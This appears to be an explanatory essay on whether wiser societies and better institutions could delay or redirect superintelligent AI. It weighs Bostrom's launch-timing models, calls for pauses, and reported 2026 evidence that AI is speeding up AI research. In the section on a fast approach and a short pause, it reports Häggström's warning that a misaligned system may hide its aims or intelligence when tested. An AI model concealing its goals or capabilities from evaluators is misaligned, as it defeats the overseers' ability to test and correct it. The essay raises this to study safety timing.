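# Can better institutions and wiser societies delay or redirect the arrival of superintelligent AI?

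## The question and the argument behind it

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has announced such a system, but several companies are working towards one, and people inside as well as outside those companies now warn about it. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking in a personal capacity, who calls an existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the present path.

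Most plans for avoiding that outcome focus on making AI systems do what their makers intend, or stopping them when they don't. A broader hope is that the societies building these systems can improve their institutions and collective judgment enough, and soon enough, to slow the building of ASI or steer it onto a safer path. The obvious worry is that institutions usually change more slowly than AI does.

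### What the words mean

ASI is commonly defined, as IEEE's *Hyper intelligence* reports, as AI that greatly exceeds people in "virtually all domains", so a program that beats every human only at chess does not qualify. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, distinguishes ASI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which performs about as well as an intelligent human, or better, across nearly all intellectual tasks. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar set a lower threshold in the bill to ban superintelligence that they introduced in September 2026. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill covers any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That includes most of what Nielsen calls AGI.

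In an unfettered ASI transition, companies and states build and deploy ASI as fast as competition allows, with no effective outside limit on pace or purpose. Rivalry pushes them toward this kind of transition. Brian Tomasik argued in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013) that a team in a race has to produce something that can win, even if the result is much worse than what the team would have built with more time. AI may also speed up its own development. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine, because designing machines is one of those activities. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, from the research group Forethought, notes that leading companies increasingly talk about having AI systems design their successors.

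Good engineering alone would not make ASI safe, because something would also have to restrain the people who control it. A perfectly obedient ASI could still do enormous damage if it obeyed a doomsday cult. For this reason, Nielsen thinks the amount of power ASI confers matters more than whether it stays under control.

Much of the world has a liberal social order, meaning institutions that limit power and let people who disagree live together, such as the rule of law, rights, elections, free inquiry and regulated markets. *The technology of liberalism* warns American readers not to confuse this sense of "liberal" with left-wing politics. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) describes the liberal toolkit as free markets that democracies govern to fix market failures, and argues that people who worry about the far future have underrated it. It cites Marx, who predicted a crisis by extrapolating from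 real downward pressure on wages, which are now far higher than they were then. This is a fair warning against extrapolating doom, but liberal societies had generations to prove Marx wrong and may not have that long with superintelligent AI. The liberal order that might restrain the AI industry also produced it, through free inquiry and free markets.

Societal wisdom is a society's ability to see its situation accurately, judge what matters, and act on that judgment together. People can easily mistake other things for it.

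John von Neumann helped found game theory, and one of his computers played a key role in building the hydrogen bomb. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for *Fortune* magazine, he asked what humanity should do about its own inventions. He offered no plan and named only three human qualities that would be needed: patience, flexibility and intelligence. *John von Neumann on how to safely progress with technology* cites the blogger Scott Alexander, who thought this sounded like the smartest man in the world admitting he wasn't sure what to do.

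A society can also know about a danger without acting wisely on it. In the same essay, von Neumann told the readers of a business magazine that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit. The world went on burning more coal and oil for decades.

Public alarm comes closest, because alarmed people want to act. But von Neumann observed that the revulsion against war that followed 1914–18 gave way under a serious political crisis twenty years later. The alarm was justified and widely shared, but it didn't produce lasting arrangements.

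The hope may also be either to delay ASI or to redirect it. Delaying it means making it arrive later than it otherwise would. Redirecting it means changing what kind of advanced AI people build, who builds it and under what limits, whether or not it arrives later. Military secrecy can delay the spread of a weapon without redirecting it. Von Neumann estimated that secrecy holds for perhaps half a decade, after which a rival has much the same weapon. The rules on ozone-destroying chemicals redirected technology without much delay, as people went on buying refrigerators that used a different coolant.

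Real policies often mix delay and redirection. In 2018 the US government pressed ASML, the Dutch company with a near-monopoly on the machines that print the most advanced chips, to restrict sales to China. Nielsen writes in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) that people in the industry say ASML's lead is surprisingly hard to copy, and guesses that catching up might take well over a decade. Sales limits like these hold one country back and so change who is likely to build ASI first. Whether they also delay ASI itself depends on what the leading countries do with their lead. The Sanders–Casar bill would redirect AI development by permanently banning one kind of AI, and delay it by pausing advanced development until a federal regulator has rules in place. Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in the present Congress.

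In an open letter, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reprints the letter, which more than 50,000 people had signed by then. These conditions tie the length of the delay to the state of society. They come close to a demand for societal wisdom, since scientific consensus concerns seeing the situation accurately and public buy-in concerns judging it together.

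### From banning inventions to improving judgment

The history can start with von Neumann's essay, which described the world as "undersized and underorganized" for its technology. On his account, faster machines since the mid-eighteenth century had mostly made operations larger rather than quicker, because human reaction times and habits limited how quickly things could happen. The tensions that came with new technology could spread over more territory and bigger political units, but by the middle of the twentieth century there was little territory left. Nuclear weapons already threatened the whole earth and climate control might soon affect it too, while each government still governed only part of it.

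Von Neumann called a ban on dangerous inventions a "pseudosolution". He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that any attempt to separate them would probably fail within a decade. Whoever broke a ban would gain a military advantage, so it would have to be enforced worldwide, and an authority capable of that could exist only if nations had already solved the problem between them. This last objection still applies. If only a wise and well-coordinated world could restrain ASI, then advising the world to become wise and well coordinated comes close to restating the problem. Von Neumann instead recommended a long run of small, correct decisions, along with new political forms. He asked whether the adjustments could come with "the necessary speed", and found hope mainly in humanity having come through similar tests before.

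In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom agreed that bans on technologies get broken. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but with something like self-replicating nanobots, a single breach could wipe out humanity. But people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order, so Bostrom proposed slowing the dangerous ones and speeding up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. He called this differential technological development. For example, vaccines and sensors should arrive before biological weapons spread.

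*Can we survive technology by John von Neumann*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, interprets von Neumann as believing such a strategy was doomed. That seems right if the strategy requires permanently separating good technology from bad. But a head start is a more modest aim, and von Neumann acknowledged that even a few years' gain can be important in military matters.

It has been harder to decide which technologies deserve the head start. Bostrom's 2002 list of protective technologies included superintelligence, on the grounds that it could advise on policy and hasten defences against nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would include it today, and gives other examples that are hard to classify. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it readier to strike first, because it has less to fear from retaliation. Some well-informed people told Nielsen that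 brain–computer interfaces are obviously defensive, and others that they are obviously offensive. Nielsen also thinks Bostrom gave up on bans too quickly, since a ban can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined developers. Public opposition seems to have stopped, or at least long delayed, certain nuclear technologies by making them too costly to develop. Nielsen recommends continually re-evaluating which work is protective, using independent judgments from diverse sources, so the strategy depends on how good those judgments are.

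Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon had already moved the idea in this direction. Their paper *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) proposed differential intellectual progress, which puts insights that reduce risk ahead of insights that increase it. For AI, work on safety, including its philosophical side, should outpace work on capabilities. Tomasik then extended the idea to society as a whole, arguing that social institutions, cooperation and philosophical sophistication should advance before dangerous technology does, because people need "a more peaceful, democratic, and enlightened world before we play with fire".

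Tomasik supports this with a thought experiment in which people in the Middle Ages develop technology very rapidly, to the verge of general AI. Their beliefs and institutions improve rapidly too, but they still make the big decisions without the centuries of political and moral learning that the slower path supplied. The outcome depends on how wise a society is when it reaches a given level of power, so a reform that speeds up wisdom and technology equally gains nothing. The argument relies on Tomasik's belief that history has improved almost steadily in these respects. Anyone who thinks institutions are now getting worse could use the same reasoning to argue against waiting, and Tomasik concedes that conditions might deteriorate, for instance through a cold war between the United States and China.

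Tomasik suggested pursuing this through liberal-arts education and more cosmopolitan thinking, and passed on proposals from the researcher Carl Shulman that included forecasting tournaments and prediction markets. Tournaments and markets of this kind are epistemic tools, which help people find out what is true, while coordination tools help parties reach agreements and check that everyone keeps them. Tomasik worried that better forecasting would also speed up technology, and that armies might use it. More recent versions of the hope rely on AI to build the tools, as in Raymond Douglas's proposal for societal uplift, a large and deliberate increase in a society's ability to reason, coordinate and steer its institutions.

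### The four premises

Set out as an argument, the hope needs four things to be true.

1. A wiser, better coordinated society would avoid an unfettered ASI transition.
2. Enough improvement can arrive before the transition does.
3. The improvement would reach and change the decisions that set the pace and direction of AI.
4. Effort spent on this does at least as much good as the same effort spent on rival strategies.

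The first premise could be false, even though it sounds almost true by definition. Careful people might study the question and decide they want ASI soon and with few restrictions, perhaps because other dangers seem worse. By 2002, Bostrom had thought about catastrophe more than almost anyone, and he wanted superintelligence early.

The second compares the time window with the lead time. The time window is the number of years left before the decisions about ASI can no longer be changed. The lead time is the number of years people need to build an improvement, adopt it and turn it into decisions that somebody enforces. For example, a forecasting system that works well but that no minister consults is still within its lead time.

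On the third point, Tomasik warned against "selective reflectiveness". If most of society slows down to think while the people chasing breakthroughs carry on at the same pace, cautious people have less chance of shaping the outcome. A rise in average wisdom could therefore fail to improve how AI turns out, or make it worse, if it doesn't reach the few people whose choices matter.

The fourth premise is about priorities. Improving whole societies in time for ASI is a long shot, unlikely to succeed but perhaps worth pursuing because the stakes are high and the alternatives are also doubtful. It has to be weighed against the other long shots. Tomasik was sympathetic but guessed that direct work on AI does more good per dollar, though he doubted that the difference was vast.

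The arguments for delay and for redirection both depend on the first three premises. For either goal, the fourth matters when someone is deciding where to put a year of work or a million dollars. A person could accept that better institutions would delay ASI and still think the money should go elsewhere.

Delay and redirection depend on the first three premises in different ways. Delay requires a strong form of the first, because the wiser society has to want to wait. It also requires the third to hold for nearly every developer capable of building ASI, since ASI arrives as soon as any one of them succeeds, regardless of what the others have agreed. Delay makes the second premise somewhat easier to satisfy, because even a short early delay lengthens the time window, so slower reforms may catch up.

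Redirection needs only a weaker version of the first premise, because a society can want a different kind of AI, or tighter limits on who controls it, without wanting it later. The improvement in institutions or wisdom may also need to reach fewer people, since a handful of leading developers, or the governments with authority over them, could change which kind of AI is built first. But redirection alone provides no extra time. The improvement has to come before developers commit to a design and governments to a set of rules, which could be well before ASI exists, and the safer system must then cope with whatever a less careful rival builds next.

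## Would a wiser society choose to delay or redirect superintelligence?

It seems almost obvious that a wise society wouldn't leave the arrival of superintelligence to competition. Raymond Douglas gives a four-step argument for this in *'AI for societal uplift' as a path to victory*.

1. Basically nobody wants the world to end.
2. If people end it anyway, they must have failed somewhere along the way at reasoning, at steering their institutions or at solving collective action problems, in which everyone acts sensibly alone and all end up worse off. A race to ASI is such a problem if every company would rather go slowly but none dares to slow down first.
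3. Above some level of competence, possibly a very high one, a society stops making these errors and removes most of the risk that humanity destroys itself, perhaps for good.
4. As AI grows more dangerous, it will also make radically better reasoning and coordination possible, which could lift societies to that level.

A society above the threshold could leave ASI unbuilt until it had learned to build it safely. But as a commenter on the essay pointed out, the earlier steps of the argument don't establish that such a threshold exists. Even if bad driving caused every crash on a road, there might be no achievable standard of driving that would prevent them all.

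### Is there a threshold?

A society could reason well and cooperate fully but still be destroyed by a danger it didn't know about. One commenter imagined a world where the first AI able to prove a certain mathematical conjecture would consume the Sun. Coordination wouldn't save that world unless somebody had worked out the danger beforehand. Douglas admitted to skipping over a lot here, and wasn't sure how to define the ability that societies need, except that it must be narrower than getting better at literally everything. The objection seems less serious for ASI than for dangers nobody has thought of. To decide to wait, a society only needs to notice that it doesn't know exactly how ASI would go wrong, and many people have already noticed this.

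A society may also keep improving without ever reaching a final threshold. Douglas accepted this and restated the goal as a tipping point, past which a society can keep solving its problems as they come up. The society's judgment then has to keep pace with its power to destroy itself. That is less than permanent safety, but it's probably enough for the premise, which concerns only one transition.

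Another commenter asked why better tools wouldn't produce a few factions that are each peaceful and well informed internally but hostile to one another, with almost all of them wrong about something crucial. Douglas didn't answer this in the discussion, and it matters a great deal for ASI. If the United States and China each became better at coordinating domestically but trusted each other no more than before, both could race harder. Douglas does list international coordination among the areas where getting people to adopt the tools could be very difficult. The premise holds only if wisdom extends across rivals, which is much harder to achieve than wisdom within any one country.

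A dictatorship can also make a society coherent. Douglas concedes in a footnote that this is the easy way to stop a civilisation from destroying itself, and that the tricky part is keeping it "anchored to the good". Governments would have to become stronger in some ways to prevent catastrophic misuse of technology, and democratic oversight of them would have to become much stronger too. One commenter feared that enough coordination would turn individuals into drones. Douglas thought this was possible but unlikely, because a society probably has to rule out only a limited number of things, though some concentration of power seems very likely.

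Keeping powerful institutions faithful to the public resembles keeping AI faithful to its makers. Douglas notes that people haven't fully solved either problem, though they have some practice with institutions. A commenter gave the example of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, which pursues stable prices and high employment and basically stays within the law. If an AI with the same powers behaved as well, that would be a major success for safety research.

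### The case for speed

Douglas also points out that some people would knowingly accept a substantial risk from ASI in return for medical advances that came soon enough to save them or their families. These people don't want the world to end, but they may not be making a mistake in taking that risk, so better reasoning might not change their minds.

Bostrom has tried to calculate how much risk is worth taking. In 2002, he argued for early superintelligence as protection from other technologies. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) instead considers the life expectancy of people already alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Critics often compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may die during surgery, but the disease will be fatal without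 it, and success would bring many more years in better health.

In the simplest model, people either launch ASI now or never do. (The paper draws no sharp line between ASI and AGI.) Without ASI, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year, which implies an average of about 1,400 more years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, then launching raises life expectancy when

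(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means any x below about 97%. Much of this comes from the 1,400. If ASI added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said that it would be misleading to call a 97% risk "acceptable" on this basis, since the model ignores so much else.

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk from launching superintelligence over time, while people keep dying at about 2.5% a year. Suppose that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The best time to launch is then about eight months from now, when the risk is still nearly 19%. Waiting another year at that point would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but ordinary deaths during the year would roughly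 cancel that benefit.

More generally, the model recommends launching once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after ASI (1/40 and 1/1,400) and r is the rate at which research reduces the risk, about 0.105 in this example. The starting risk doesn't appear in the formula. People who start at 50% should wait more than nine years, but they too should launch at nearly 19%.

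Long waits make sense when safety research progresses at a moderate rate, or when the starting risk is very high. With a starting risk of 50%, people should launch at once if research removes only 1% of the risk a year, because waiting gains them too little. If it removes 90% a year, they should wait less than two years, because by then most of the risk will be gone.

Bostrom then adds more realistic preferences. Discounting means caring less about a year of life the later it comes. It lengthens the wait at first, because most of what ASI offers is centuries away while the danger is immediate. If life after ASI would also be twice as good, the wait shortens again. Risk aversion then lengthens it somewhat: few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying on the spot. These are the best waiting times when research removes a tenth of the remaining risk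 each year:

| Assumptions, each added to those above | 20% starting risk | 50% starting risk | 80% starting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Discounting at 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life after ASI twice as good | launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

So hurrying isn't always the best choice in these models. Someone who put the risk at 50% and expected this rate of progress would want to wait at least six years in every row of the table, even if they cared nothing about future generations. Wise people who share Bostrom's values could still disagree about timing because they disagree about the danger.

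Old, sick and poor people have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch of superintelligence than people who are young and comfortable. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best delay shorter for the world as a whole. This assumes that the worst off would get the life-extending treatments. One commenter noted that if only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change.

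### A fast approach and a short pause

So far the models have treated every year of safety research as equally useful. Bostrom doubts this, because before AGI exists researchers can study only its predecessors. Once they have the system itself, they can test it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to speed up their own work. He expects rapid progress at that stage, followed by diminishing returns.

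One of Bostrom's scenarios puts AGI five years away. Research removes 5% of the risk a year until then, 70% a year for the first few months after AGI arrives and 25% a year for another year, before slowing down again. If people could choose the whole schedule, and the starting risk was 20% or 50%, the best plan would be to build AGI immediately and pause for about 1.3 years before deploying it, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". ASI would then arrive 3.7 years earlier than by default.

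But the case for hurrying relies heavily on the assumption of a burst, and there is reason to doubt it. The mathematician Olle Häggström, a critic of Bostrom's paper, warns in *Full speed ahead!* that a misaligned superintelligent system may know enough about its situation to hide its aims or its intelligence, and he points to early signs of such awareness in existing systems. A system that can recognise a test may be harder to test than its weaker predecessors. If so, Bostrom's scenarios undervalue the years before AGI and overvalue the pause afterwards.

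### When future generations count

All these calculations use a person-affecting view, which considers only people who already exist. Bostrom chose this view and left the interests of possible future people for later work. He doesn't endorse it as a complete account of ethics, and he mentions that his 2003 paper found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely.

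The best delay in the timing model grows quickly once people care even modestly about future generations. A commenter in the online discussion reran the model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% starting risk and research that cuts the remaining risk by a tenth each year, the best delay grew from eight months to 11 years. The longer wait lowers the risk at launch from nearly 19% to about 6%, and people can still expect about 1,000 years of life. Immediate launch was no longer the best choice in any scenario. When people were willing to give up half their life expectancy, the best delay was at least 28 years in every scenario.

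The change is greater still if only the survival of civilisation counts. Ordinary deaths then don't affect the calculation, and the only drawback of waiting is the chance that something else destroys civilisation first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs that chance against the risk of launching. The best time to launch is when the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster, in proportion, than the other dangers are reducing the chance of survival. If those dangers amounted to 0.1% a year, a figure chosen purely for illustration, waiting would be worthwhile for about 29 years in the example with the 20% starting risk, until the risk of launching had fallen below 1%. Even so, Binder was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few percent, and noted that selfish actors should accept more.

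People have long disputed how much weight future people deserve. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) calls the usual neglect of the distant future a serious mistake. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* replies that nobody would accept a devastating war because of calculations about the next billion years, since nobody can predict that far ahead. This is a reasonable worry about most long-range forecasts, but the consequences of extinction are easier to predict. The 11-year result requires no foresight beyond knowing that if everyone dies, there will be no later generations.

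*The standard case for delaying AI* raises a stranger objection. If AI systems replaced humanity and built an advanced civilisation, the universe would still contain minds whose lives might have great value, and a strictly impartial utilitarian would have no reason to prefer human minds. Counting every future mind therefore needn't favour delay. Few human societies seem likely to reason this way about their own replacement, and the argument depends on the AI systems having experiences that matter.

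What people care about is less clear. One commenter on Bostrom's paper cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants, asked in the plainest way, didn't find human extinction uniquely bad. Another pointed out that governments plan centuries ahead for nuclear waste. Bostrom replied that they spend far more on amenities for living citizens and often leave their successors with large debts. Both sides have a point, but a wiser society might not keep the priorities of present governments. The rerun shows that fairly small changes to those priorities would be enough for it to want a longer wait.

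### The patient's consent

Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts years of well-being and mostly leaves out what people want. He suspects that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000, and would think the offer crazy. In the online discussion, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that the calculation misses people's wishes for their children to live happily, for the world not to end, and for it to remain understandable.

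Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He said that concern for children favours waiting but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and he suggested that the two roughly cancel out. He thought AI might help people understand the world by explaining it better. He left the wish that the world not end for a separate analysis. That is a large omission if the question is what a society would choose, because the wish is widespread and favours caution.

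Häggström also objects that heart patients consent to their own operations, whereas an ASI launch would impose its risks on everyone, including people who had refused. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, but he doesn't demand unanimity, which would amount to a ban. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that an analysis of the risks can inform a patient's choice without settling who gets to choose. He added that the process that decides the outcome probably won't be ideal or fully legitimate, so the practical question may be how different people should try to influence it.

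This is a fair defence of doing the calculation. But a wise society would presumably want to know whether people consent before launching anything, and asking billions of people would take time. Requiring consent would delay ASI even if most people turned out to want it.

### Growing wiser without superintelligence

The surgery comparison also assumes that there's only one treatment. In the online discussion, Oliver Sourbut, who has written about using AI to support human reasoning, argued that Bostrom implicitly offers a choice between ASI that can solve nearly any problem and a world with no hope of becoming wiser or more capable. He called this a false dichotomy. Sourbut thinks people can get very ambitious benefits from technology, including AI, without building systems that combine autonomy with general intelligence. Each gain in wisdom would also make the next badly judged gamble a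 little less likely. He accepts that some obstacles might be impossible to overcome without ASI, and worries in particular that weaker AI could spread the means of destruction so widely that only ASI could control them.

Bostrom's own models show how much this alternative could matter. He writes that if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch AGI in 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to live to see it. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, as another commenter complained. Bostrom replied that progress in longevity medicine has been slow, although AI short of full superintelligence might speed it up. He also expects clinical trials to delay any treatments that come from near-AGI systems. Trials would presumably delay an ASI's treatments too, but in his models the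 death rate drops as soon as ASI launches, which makes the alternative look worse by comparison.

Bostrom made a larger concession in the same discussion. If people could somehow become "both individually and collectively safe", he wrote, even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower and more cautious pace. Individual safety depends mainly on medicine. Collective safety means avoiding things like nuclear war, engineered pandemics and a breakdown of order, which Douglas's better coordinated society is supposed to be good at. So part of Bostrom's case for speed depends on the world staying as dangerous as it is now.

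The same applies to much of Bostrom's case against pauses. He lists more than a dozen ways they could backfire. A pause could come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or become a permanent ban. It could let chips and algorithms accumulate until progress resumed explosively, or require an enforcement system that drifted towards totalitarianism. Many of these are failures of judgment or coordination that a wiser society would be less likely to make, so it could reasonably attempt pauses that would be reckless now. The danger of totalitarian enforcement is harder to dismiss, because an effective worldwide ban needs strong enforcement however wise the society imposing it is.

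Bostrom's preferred course could bring ASI sooner than the default, so it gives little support to the idea that wise people would always choose delay. But it would redirect the process by separating the building of AGI from its deployment and using safety test results to decide when to go ahead. This requires someone to be able to stop before deployment. A company with a lead over its rivals could use that time for extra precautions, but Bostrom notes that the leaders are currently only a few months ahead, and it may be hard to tell who they are. A pause of 1.3 years would therefore need the agreement of competing companies, and probably of competing governments.

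## How much time there is

An agreement between competing companies to pause before deploying superintelligence would be useless if one of them had already deployed it. The second premise concerns deadlines of this kind. Nobody knows when it will be too late to act, and that may happen before superintelligence exists, for instance if a government has already rebuilt its armed forces around one company's systems and refuses to discuss limits on them. But in autumn 2026, two leading companies shared data that they normally keep secret, which gave outsiders a better view of how fast AI is improving.

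### AI that speeds up AI research

From August to October 2026, a small team from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025.

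The estimate relies on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025, scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR got figures from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the data in other ways, and the figure fell to 1.4 when it included models from every developer. A doubling is therefore a reasonable but imprecise central estimate.

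The cause of the acceleration matters more than the exact figure for how much time there is. If Anthropic had sped up only by buying chips faster, progress would slow when the money ran short. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident this isn't the explanation. METR tentatively estimates that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

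Outsiders can't fully check these conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's team found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of this evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The public evidence is weaker. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see steady progress with a single jump, when Anthropic's Mythos model appeared. The scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend.

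Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and automation is a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors in early November that it might meet the threshold imminently. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed in current ones.

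Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working for overall progress to double. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The calculation has three steps:

1. AI capabilities depend on computing power and on algorithms. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
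2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments, which also need computing power. If the two matter equally, doubling the labour alone raises output only by the square root of two. Improving algorithms two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Researchers use up the easy ideas first, so AI has to contribute more and more just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that the necessary boost to labour is now about tenfold.

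Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelvefold. Cotra compares this to researchers living in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. The figure is very uncertain and would change a lot if experiments mattered much more or less than labour. But Cotra writes that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

In another extrapolation, the writer Benjamin Todd projects that Claude will be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. Mowshowitz, who quotes the projection, thinks the world is running out of time. These extrapolations assume that recent trends will continue, and trends in technology often change. Still, some well-informed people had expected less. Mowshowitz notes that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had forecast a speed-up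 of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### What the loss figures add

Language models first learn by predicting text, and their pretraining loss measures how badly they predict it. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He hoped that developers would use it as a basis for shared safety standards.

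*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This apparently strong evidence for a short window also has a more ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, the company cleared a backlog and used computing power that it had accumulated in the meantime. If so, the loss should soon fall more slowly again, whereas acceleration driven by AI should keep it falling fast. The data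 cover only a few months at one company, which is too little to show which explanation is right.

Two capability indexes stayed on trend while OpenAI's loss did not, according to a METR research note of 5 December covered in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

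Loss also misses part of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but they scored 127 and 149 for capability. A return to slower gains in loss therefore wouldn't prove that the window had lengthened.

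Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures of capability. Three sped up at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The fourth kept rising at a steady pace. It comes from a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Recent training hasn't focused on those conditions, so AI may be speeding up most on the kinds of task developers train it for. Those could include much of AI research.

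### Reasons to expect a longer window

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models when acceleration would continue even if nobody added more researchers or chips. In the model, this happens only if a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the speed of further improvement by more than 1%. Below that level, growth fades unless people keep adding resources.

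Machines that design better machines, as I. J. Good imagined, would not necessarily set off an intelligence explosion. Ideas may become harder to find faster than the machines become better at finding them, or the machines may run short of computing power for experiments. Acceleration could also sustain itself for a while before hitting one of these limits.

A paper published in September estimates that for AI to keep up the acceleration of AI research alone, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make that research at least 15% more productive. Since coding agents arrived, the figure has been around 9%. This is the best quantitative reason to expect more time, though the paper calls the calculation rough and says that the return has been rising. The estimate also predates METR's assessment. The two findings are compatible, because AI can double the pace of research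 while companies are still adding chips and staff, yet be unable to keep up the acceleration without those additions.

Researchers at Google DeepMind, including its co-founder Shane Legg, leave open a wide range of dates for ASI. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year, because hardware performance grows by a factor of 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and algorithmic efficiency by 3. They think this could continue until at least the end of the decade, which would multiply effective computing power by a thousand. But they consider it equally possible that the present approach will reach its limits by then, and that even human-level AGI will take longer than a few years. They also define ASI more strictly, as AI that outperforms large organisations rather than the best individuals, so a forecast using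 their definition would probably give a later date.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a more sceptical view, arguing that AI could be a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt. If they are right, there may be plenty of time for ordinary reform.

Neither one year nor several decades seems the best single guess for the window. A one-year window requires the acceleration to keep compounding unimpeded, while a window of several decades requires AI to run into serious limits, and METR found no sign of any in the next year. The new evidence makes short windows more likely than they looked a year ago, but it would be a mistake to plan around a single date.

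### A century in a decade

Calendar years can also mislead, because more may happen in each of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI able to do human research would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI researchers that companies could run grows about 25-fold, because the cost of running a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year and the chips available to run models increase about 2.5 times. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to the AI rate. The argument assumes that present trends last until then, and they expect slower progress in fields such as drug development that depend on slow or expensive experiments.

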